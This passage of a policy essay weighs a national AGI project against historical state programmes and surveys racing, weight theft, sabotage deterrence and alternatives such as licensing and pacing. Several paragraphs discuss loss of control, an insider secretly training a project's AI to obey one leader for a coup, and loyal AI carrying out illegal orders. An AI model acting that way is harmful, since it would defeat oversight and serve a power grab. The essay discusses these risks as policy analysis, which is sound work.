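The economist Sebastien Laye suggested a more precise target in his Washington Examiner essay proposing an Operation Warp Speed for AI. The government would set definitions and tests for AI that compresses ten years of AI research into one. But such a speed-up would be hard to verify. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could make only a rough estimate of the speed-up, at about twofold. A project could set clear intermediate goals, such as finishing a data centre of a certain size by a certain date, but meeting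 them wouldn't show that it had built AGI.

Physicists on the Manhattan Project understood their problem better than AI developers understand theirs, though people often exaggerate the difference. Henry Smyth, who wrote the official report on the bomb, said that nuclear physics in 1940 was in too many respects "an art, rather than a science." Still, physicists knew that splitting uranium released energy and that a chain reaction was possible in principle, and they produced one in December 1942. AI developers can predict some features of a large model from smaller ones, but they have no theory for estimating how much compute superintelligence would need, even to within a factor of ten, or for determining whether today's methods can produce it.

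Ord considers the feasibility of an atomic bomb one of the most important secrets of the war. Governments hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might take decades, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built. Nobody has yet demonstrated that superintelligence is possible, so a government committing to a national AI project would know less about whether its goal was achievable than Stalin did in August 1945.

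AI also has private customers. Only governments wanted atomic bombs and Moon landings, so neither programme faced commercial competitors or pressure to keep prices low. The US government created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large energy projects that industry considered too risky, but their fuel had to compete on price. The corporation closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support. An AI project would face private competitors whose products improve every few months. If it fell a year behind, even government departments might prefer to buy from the companies.

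One advantage of the mass market for the state is that customers and investors already pay for most AI development. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes that investors have promised at least $100 billion to Stargate, a private data-centre venture, while the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. But a government that took over the AI companies and kept their best models secret would lose much of this funding.

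Groves didn't need public consent for the bomb, because the public didn't know about it. The War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding. The final cost was about fifteen times the original estimate. An AI project couldn't be kept secret like this. Harris and Harris's interviewees agreed that its electricity use would reveal it, and local opposition has already stopped some private data centres.

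Fear of a rival can build support for a large project even when the fear is mistaken. American scientists believed they were racing Germany to the bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, three months before Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The Soviet lead in space was real when Apollo began. The current American Moon programme has no similar race behind it, and The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* expects it to have spent about $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028, compared with $290 billion for Apollo at the same point. A national AI project would probably need a rival that frightened voters for years, but the public evidence that China has a comparable project is weak.

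A national project also depends on who employs the researchers and owns the equipment. The Manhattan Project created a new industry, as Wellerstein observes in *The Manhattan Project*, so the government had no established companies to take over. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls the state's small role in AI a departure from the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Stewart and Maykish, however, point in *AI-for-Science* to the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories and its supercomputers as a base for a national platform. Those may be enough for a scientific platform, but AI companies own far more of the relevant chips and employ most of the leading researchers. Laye says nearly all the top research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

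Scientists were scarce in 1942 too, and money couldn't quickly produce more of them. The war gave them a strong reason to join the Manhattan Project, particularly the many Jewish physicists who had fled Hitler. An AI project might find it harder to recruit people who already do similar work for much higher pay, unless they came to share the government's view of the danger.

### Is training a large model now a supply problem?

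The best reply to these doubts is that building advanced AI now depends largely on chips, electricity and construction, which states know how to organise. Ord divides the work on the bomb into "insight", where talented people make sudden progress, and "grind", where money and labour produce steady progress. Most of the budget went on grind, with about two-thirds spent on construction and 8% on scientific work. According to Restricted Data, the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, which enriched the uranium, accounted for 63% of spending by the end of 1945, and Los Alamos for about 4%.

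AI spending has a similar pattern, and a government could build data centres and power stations. But companies are already doing this on a larger scale than either historical programme, so the government's experience would mainly help with permits and electricity. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that if AI depends on huge infrastructure projects, an all-out race would favour China over the United States, because China is especially good at building them.

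A small share of the budget can also decide whether the rest is useful. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their sample was impure, and concluded that it wouldn't work in a reactor. They never discovered the mistake and had to rely on heavy water, which was very hard to obtain. AI companies face many such technical choices, and they use much of their research compute on experiments to settle them. A state could supply the chips for these experiments, but it would still need people who knew which ones to run.

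### Programmes that people cite less often

Using the Manhattan Project as a model means picking a programme that succeeded. All five major powers in the Second World War tried to develop a bomb, but only the United States, with British help, had one before the war ended. Later state programmes have also had mixed results.

| Programme | Aim | Public cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | Computers that reason logically and understand ordinary language | about $400 million | Working prototypes with almost no commercial use |
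| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence for the armed forces | about $1 billion | Faster computers and some useful software, but no general machine intelligence |
| Sematech, United States, 1987–1996 | Help American chipmakers catch up with Japan | over $800 million, with similar sums from industry | American companies regained the lead, partly for other reasons |
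| Human Genome Project, international, 1990–2003 | Read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005 | about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | Declared complete two years early, with some gaps |
| Operation Warp Speed, United States, 2020–2021 | 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021 | about $18 billion by late 2020 | Two authorised vaccines within seven months, but far fewer doses than planned |

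The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing programmes are the closest precedents in subject, because both tried to make machines intelligent. For the Fifth Generation, Japan's trade ministry chose computers designed for logical reasoning. Its engineers built them, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones, and AI researchers later had more success with systems that learn from data. In 1992 the ministry offered the programme's software free to anyone. A state can therefore meet its engineering targets and still fail because it chose the wrong technical approach.

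America's Strategic Computing Initiative was partly a response to Japan's programme. The military research agency DARPA planned a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The schedule assumed that computer vision and automated reasoning would improve in time, but they didn't. Deadlines can speed up engineering, but these improvements needed new scientific ideas, which a deadline can't guarantee. The vehicle could eventually follow roads at low speed but was no use in combat, and DARPA moved much of its effort into faster computers.

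AI methods are far stronger now than in the 1980s, so a state programme might succeed today despite these failures. But the failures show how risky it would be for one to commit for a decade to the current design of language models. The Manhattan Project avoided this risk by funding alternatives, which would be harder for an AI project that used nearly all its chips for a single training run.

In 1998 Celera, a private company, began competing with the Human Genome Project, promising to finish in three years for about a tenth of the cost. Within months the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003. The two announced rough drafts together in June 2000. Comparing their costs is misleading, because Celera also used the public project's data. But the episode suggests that competition can speed up a state programme, and a government that merged all the leading AI companies would lose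 that pressure from domestic rivals.

Coral's *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* proposes the genome project as a model for AI and calls the nuclear analogy counterproductive. The genome project's laboratories put new data online within a day, so it is a suitable model for a programme meant to spread scientific benefits, but a poor one for the commission's race to AGI or for Harris and Harris's plan, which puts secrecy first.

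Sematech is the best precedent for getting rival companies to work together. Fourteen American chipmakers joined and at first planned to develop manufacturing methods together. Members were reluctant to share their most valuable knowledge, so the consortium turned to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. AI companies might likewise cooperate on security, electricity and testing but resist sharing their training methods. A voluntary merger like the one Aschenbrenner predicted would have to overcome this resistance.

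Operation Warp Speed supported six vaccines based on three technologies and paid companies to start manufacturing before they had trial results. Pfizer refused development money but accepted a large advance order. This approach succeeded because companies already had promising designs, large trials could show whether the vaccines worked, and the main obstacle was the cost of preparing to make a vaccine that might fail. The lesson is that public money speeds up private work most when it removes a financial risk that companies won't take alone.

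The bomb, the Moon landing, the genome and the vaccines all had clear tests of success, while the two attempts at machine intelligence didn't. A clear test may not fully explain why a project succeeds, since people can usually define success precisely only when a field is already close to achieving it. Either way, the lack of a clear test is a bad sign for a state AGI project.

### Which model fits?

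Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model for AI because Apollo was public and civilian. They think a secret military project would make people distrust AI, as they believe happened with nuclear power, and would encourage a dangerous race with China. They also argue that a country gains more from using AI throughout its economy than from inventing it first. Their project would teach people to use AI, develop applications in health and education, fund alternatives to today's main AI designs, and invest in safety, data and energy.

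Chessen and Martell make a good case for openness, and funding neglected technical approaches is a sensible use of public money. But their programme resembles Apollo less than they suggest. Apollo had one goal and a deadline, and the government ended it once NASA had met that goal. Their programme has many aims and looks more like the energy research that followed the oil crisis. They also say the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, or $100 billion today, but that was the share in the peak year.

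In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. She accepts that they draw attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from a model comes later, when many users misuse it after a public release, which has no equivalent for nuclear weapons.

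Because of this difference, an AI project would have to keep deciding who could use each new model and for what, whereas the Manhattan Project could hand a finished weapon to one customer. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, but a crash programme is meant to produce the technology sooner.

The economic historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that the main difference between the Manhattan Project and AI is who pays. He quotes his own *Financial Times* column, where he wrote that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" are fuelling today's dangerous technologies. In the column, he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-led industrial policy and says AI grew out of the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. He also repeats a colleague's remark that winding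 down the Manhattan Project wouldn't have crashed the stock market.

Tooze identifies a practical problem that most proposals don't address. A government that nationalised or merged the AI companies would have to decide what happened to their investors and lenders, and a sudden halt could damage the whole economy. Groves didn't face this problem. Private profit makes a takeover more expensive and gives powerful people a reason to oppose it, but a state project is still possible, since contractors played a central part in the historical programmes too.

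The nuclear analogy may fit the people building AI better than the institutions. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds that the atomic scientists gave much the same reasons for continuing as AI developers give today. On that basis, he thinks superintelligence will very probably be built if it is feasible. This is a reason to take the race seriously, but it doesn't show how a government should organise a national AI project.

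Laye's Warp Speed model requires the least from the government, which would define the target, coordinate computing power, protect the laboratories from spies and fund a few ambitious projects at public laboratories and start-ups. The model fits the ownership of AI better than the alternatives because researchers would stay where they are. Laye cites a workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where six professional forecasters and five policy experts had considerable doubts that the government could directly manage such specialised and dispersed talent.

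Laye is certain that such a programme would, within twelve months, produce AI that does a decade of research in a year. Nothing in the history of Warp Speed supports that confidence. The vaccine makers started with years of research on their methods and needed help with factories and financial risk. AI companies already have investors willing to take most of the financial risk, and nobody knows whether the research will succeed. The Warp Speed model helps most in areas that companies have neglected, such as independent tests and security against foreign intelligence services, which would be useful even if the government never tried to build AGI.

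## Would a national project reduce the dangers or add to them?

Investors already spend more on AI than the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost, so the better arguments for a national project are about safety. Supporters say that a single project would be harder to steal from and would stop American companies racing one another. They also say it would put public officials in charge of dangerous decisions, and might gain a long enough lead to slow down when it mattered.

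Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the most careful test of these claims, compares a single project with several competing ones. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging them would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way.

### Keeping models from thieves

A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could also draw on the government's best security staff.

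Forethought agrees that a single project would be harder to steal from, but doesn't agree that theft would be less likely. The number of weak points depends partly on how many projects there are, but also on how many people and buildings they involve, so a big enough project could have more weak points than several companies do now. It would also attract more determined attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. The government could instead protect several companies or make them protect themselves, and companies with a lot of money at stake might meet even very strict standards.

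Better security would keep out criminals and weaker states, but China has the means to keep trying to steal AI models, and a national project would give it a stronger motive. Forethought therefore expects merging to do more to stop dangerous AI spreading widely than to stop China getting it. This is a problem for Harris and Harris, whose plan for a national project is mainly about China. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal a current model if it wanted to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that even a government project could keep a superpower out.

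### A lead to spend on safety

Companies that fear being overtaken have a reason to cut short their safety tests, and merging them into one national project would remove that reason. But teams inside one project can also race each other, and regulation could restrain companies without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research partly to look responsible.

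Forethought considers the period between human-level AI and superintelligence the most valuable time for safety work. A country would need a long lead to pause then without being overtaken by a foreign rival. Speeding up American AI now might therefore reduce racing later, and pooling the companies' chips is the obvious way to speed it up.

A national project would reduce the dangers only if China didn't respond. China might merge its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might also slow the American project. Even if it got well ahead, it might not be able to pause, because politicians would have won funding for it by warning voters about losing to China, and a pause would look like losing.

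Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races could be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of its AI. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Two governments could each believe they were stronger, and one might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so announcing an American project as a race could lead China to start racing too.

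Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks a race to build AGI would end badly even for the winner. After the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, Tegmark (2024) called the contest "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. He argued that AGI would by definition be better than people at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself at a terrifying rate. He also argued that nobody knows how to control such a system and that a race would leave no time to find out.

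Tegmark is right that the problem of control is unsolved and that hurrying makes it harder to solve. He is less convincing when he treats the outcome as almost inevitable and says the experts agree. Forethought's researchers, who also take the danger seriously, put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. How quickly AGI would improve itself depends on the returns to research and the supply of chips, so it can't be inferred from a definition of AGI.

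Tegmark's argument against building AGI in a hurry applies to private companies as well as governments, and a supporter of a national project could reply that only a government has the authority to stop. He would rather build "Tool AI" for industry, science, health care and defence. That would avoid the danger at home, but it wouldn't reassure a government that thought its rival was still working on AGI.

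### How long does a lead last?

Much of the fear behind these arguments comes from the premise that a small lead will become decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. It says it is deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help make smarter AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this a "phase change", a point beyond which the leader can hold or widen its lead for good.

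Leads in AI are currently short. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its capabilities index. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, a level Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

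The four-month estimate may be too low. The 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of whether AI can follow furniture assembly from photographs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the overall gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Companies also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so the real lead is longer than comparisons of released models show.

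Still, a lead of four to eight months is far from permanent, and copying is one reason it is so short. In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) reports that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

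This disagreement affects how much a national project would gain from secrecy. Distillation requires access to the leading model's answers, so a project that kept its best model secret would stop it. The American lead would then grow considerably if the official is right, but much less if Chinese developers owe most of their progress to their own research. They might also steal the model's weights, which would eliminate the lead immediately.

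A fast takeoff could make a lead of a few months much more valuable. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models gained about one point a month on Epoch AI's index. Suppose the leader automates its research and becomes ten times as fast, while a follower four months behind stays at the old pace. The leader would gain about 40 points before the follower could automate its own research. That is more than the 33 points between the original GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). With a twofold speed-up, roughly what METR measured at Anthropic in October, the leader would gain only 8 points.

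The calculation assumes that the tenfold speed-up arrives at once and that the follower can't copy or steal anything in the meantime. The leader would also have to turn better AI into power over its rival within those four months. Wildeford and Delaney think a rival could protect its nuclear forces well enough to still be able to strike back. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's search for submarines and mobile missiles. RAND, the research institute, suggests that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it handled AI accidents better.

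The premise looks false at today's pace of progress. It becomes plausible if takeoff is fast, the leader keeps its secrets, and its AI can quickly produce something that overrides nuclear deterrence. The third condition has the least evidence.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

A government can act on the premise without being sure of it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that a great power would try to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance. It would begin by spying on the project, then move to covert sabotage, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. They argue that if every state expects this, none will make such a bid. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

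This is a direct objection to a Manhattan Project for AI, which would be the most obvious bid for dominance a state could make. It would also be an easy target, because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily (Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that states have sabotaged dangerous research before. The Allies sabotaged Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, and the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's.

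Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such threats would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it and can almost certainly hit back. AI improves a little at a time, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Sabotage might also fail, since a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and the saboteur would risk retaliation. In 2018 the United States indicated that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear strike.

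Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line, and that they have proposed one anyway, a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human involvement. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years under most projections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also makes deterrence depend on rivals being able to see dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Deterrence by sabotage therefore suits a takeoff that is fast enough to alarm governments and still leaves them time to stop it.

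The critics have the stronger argument about stability. But Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger comes from the bid for dominance and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A national project presented as a race would increase that danger.

The security that supporters most want from a national project could make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, a frightened rival could use only missiles to stop them. A leading state could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses ways to do this, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern a model's behaviour, or using hardware that prevents AI from gaining certain abilities. But rivals would want to check these promises, and a secret project could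 hardly allow inspections.

### Who would control the project?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Congress and the courts can restrain a public programme in ways that don't apply to a private firm. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, these checks are a serious argument for public authority over it.

Public authority over AI doesn't require public control of the only leading laboratory, however. Forethought describes several ways in which merging the laboratories would concentrate power:

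- **Fewer watchdogs:** Rival companies have the expertise to detect wrongdoing and a motive to expose it.
- **Less access:** Competing companies have to sell their best AI to stay in business, while a monopoly could keep it.
- **Closer ties to the president:** Five companies can't all work as closely with the White House as a single project could.

In the extreme case, someone inside the project could prepare a coup by secretly training its AI to obey one person, and fewer outside experts would be in a position to find out. Chan and colleagues add that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and that a government that automated its main functions would need fewer people. AI trained to be loyal to one leader might carry out illegal orders that soldiers and officials could refuse.

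A well-designed project could reduce these risks. Its founders could forbid it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. Forethought suggests limiting it to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But a company must share its products or go bankrupt, whereas the project would share its models only because a policy required it. Forethought hasn't seen a plan that explains what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

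Separate companies could concentrate power too. If one automated its research first and left the others behind, it would become a monopoly that answered to shareholders. Forethought's remedy is to require the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. In another paper, Forethought estimates that effective training compute is growing more than tenfold a year, so at today's pace the rule would limit a lead to just under a year. That is longer than the current gap, so the rule would have little effect now. In a takeoff ten times as fast, it would limit the lead to about a month without any change to the law.

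A fast takeoff would also make it harder for any leader to use public authority well. Forethought illustrates this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed they would have taken a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within a day. A president in charge of a national AI project might face a series of such decisions, with fewer independent experts to consult.

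Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. That seems right, but it is reassuring only if the government can run a project well. A government capable of that could probably also regulate several companies well, and mistakes in regulation would be easier to correct than mistakes in running a project.

### Other ways to deal with the same dangers

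Most of the dangers that supporters want a national project to address could also be addressed in other ways. The table lists the main alternatives and what each assumes about takeoff.

| Measure | Dangers it addresses | What it assumes about takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| National project | Theft, racing at home, private control of dangerous decisions | Slow enough to set up the project first |
| Outside evaluators | Hidden abilities, poor oversight, secret misuse | Slow enough for people to examine each model |
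| Licensing | Unsafe training and releases | Slow enough for officials to decide before the next model exists |
| Limits on pace | Loss of control, too little time to adapt | Could be fast, but governments can slow it |
| Ban on superintelligence | Loss of control, decisive advantage | Could be fast, but officials can recognise the dangerous step beforehand |
| Joint international project | Racing between states, dominance by one country | Slow enough for years of negotiation |
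| Resilience | Attacks, accidents, panic in a crisis | Any speed, though defences may fall behind in a fast one |

Outside evaluation has gone furthest in practice. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access like that of its employees. The company can demand narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI has made agreements with four organisations, though it can delay what they publish. Evaluators have already made a difference. In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when a three-week test of its safeguards began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs of its most capable models.

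But these arrangements are voluntary, and an evaluator who reports a danger may lack the power to stop it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a new model internally, because automated research takes place inside the company. They compare embedded auditors to the inspectors who work at American nuclear power stations.

Licensing would let officials block dangerous AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals before Congress, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government this power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That would be too late to control a model that a company used only to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do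 more to address this by putting government evaluators inside the companies and allowing limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, about when Daniel Kokotajlo expects automated coding. That would be early enough for a slow takeoff but perhaps slightly too late for a fast one. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly written licensing powers to slow down every company except its favourite.

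Limits on pace are the most direct answer to a fast takeoff. In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

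The waiting period is a clever idea because it sets a minimum time between generations of models. A wait of 60 to 90 days would limit a company to four to six generations of much stronger models a year, however fast its AI worked, though that could still be enough for a fast takeoff.

One wait would also use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead. A country could perhaps wait alone once. After that it would need an agreement with its rivals and a way to check that they were waiting too, which is why the employees asked for an international effort. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established companies often benefit from rules that new ones can't afford to follow, but a wait that applied only to the strongest models would mostly hold back the leaders.

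Some legislators would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would address the cause of a software-driven explosion, but it is hard to separate AI that builds better AI from AI that helps with research. Anthropic estimates that AI already led 26% of the company's research in August, and a law would have to set a higher threshold and define how to measure it.

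A ban would protect against both a company and a government gaining overwhelming power, which no national project could do. But it would bind only Americans, and anyone who believed China was close to superintelligence would see it as surrender.

A joint international project would address that fear by including other countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how governments might build AGI together. One model is Intelsat, the consortium the United States and its allies set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Forethought says this model treats AGI as commercial infrastructure, not as a weapon or a science project, and discusses voting rules that might make an American-led coalition workable. The most dangerous rivalry would remain unless China joined, which would require far more trust than exists now. Any version could also become a worldwide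 monopoly, which would raise the same problem of who would restrain it. Heads of state issued a joint call for control of frontier AI in September 2026, but negotiating a treaty and building a laboratory would probably take years.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend preparing for advanced AI without trying to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

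Resilience requires no agreement with China and no merger at home, and it would be useful even if takeoff never happened. Its weakness is that some defences depend on factories and people. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. AI might speed up the design of both, but in a fast takeoff people would still have to wait for factories to make the vaccine.
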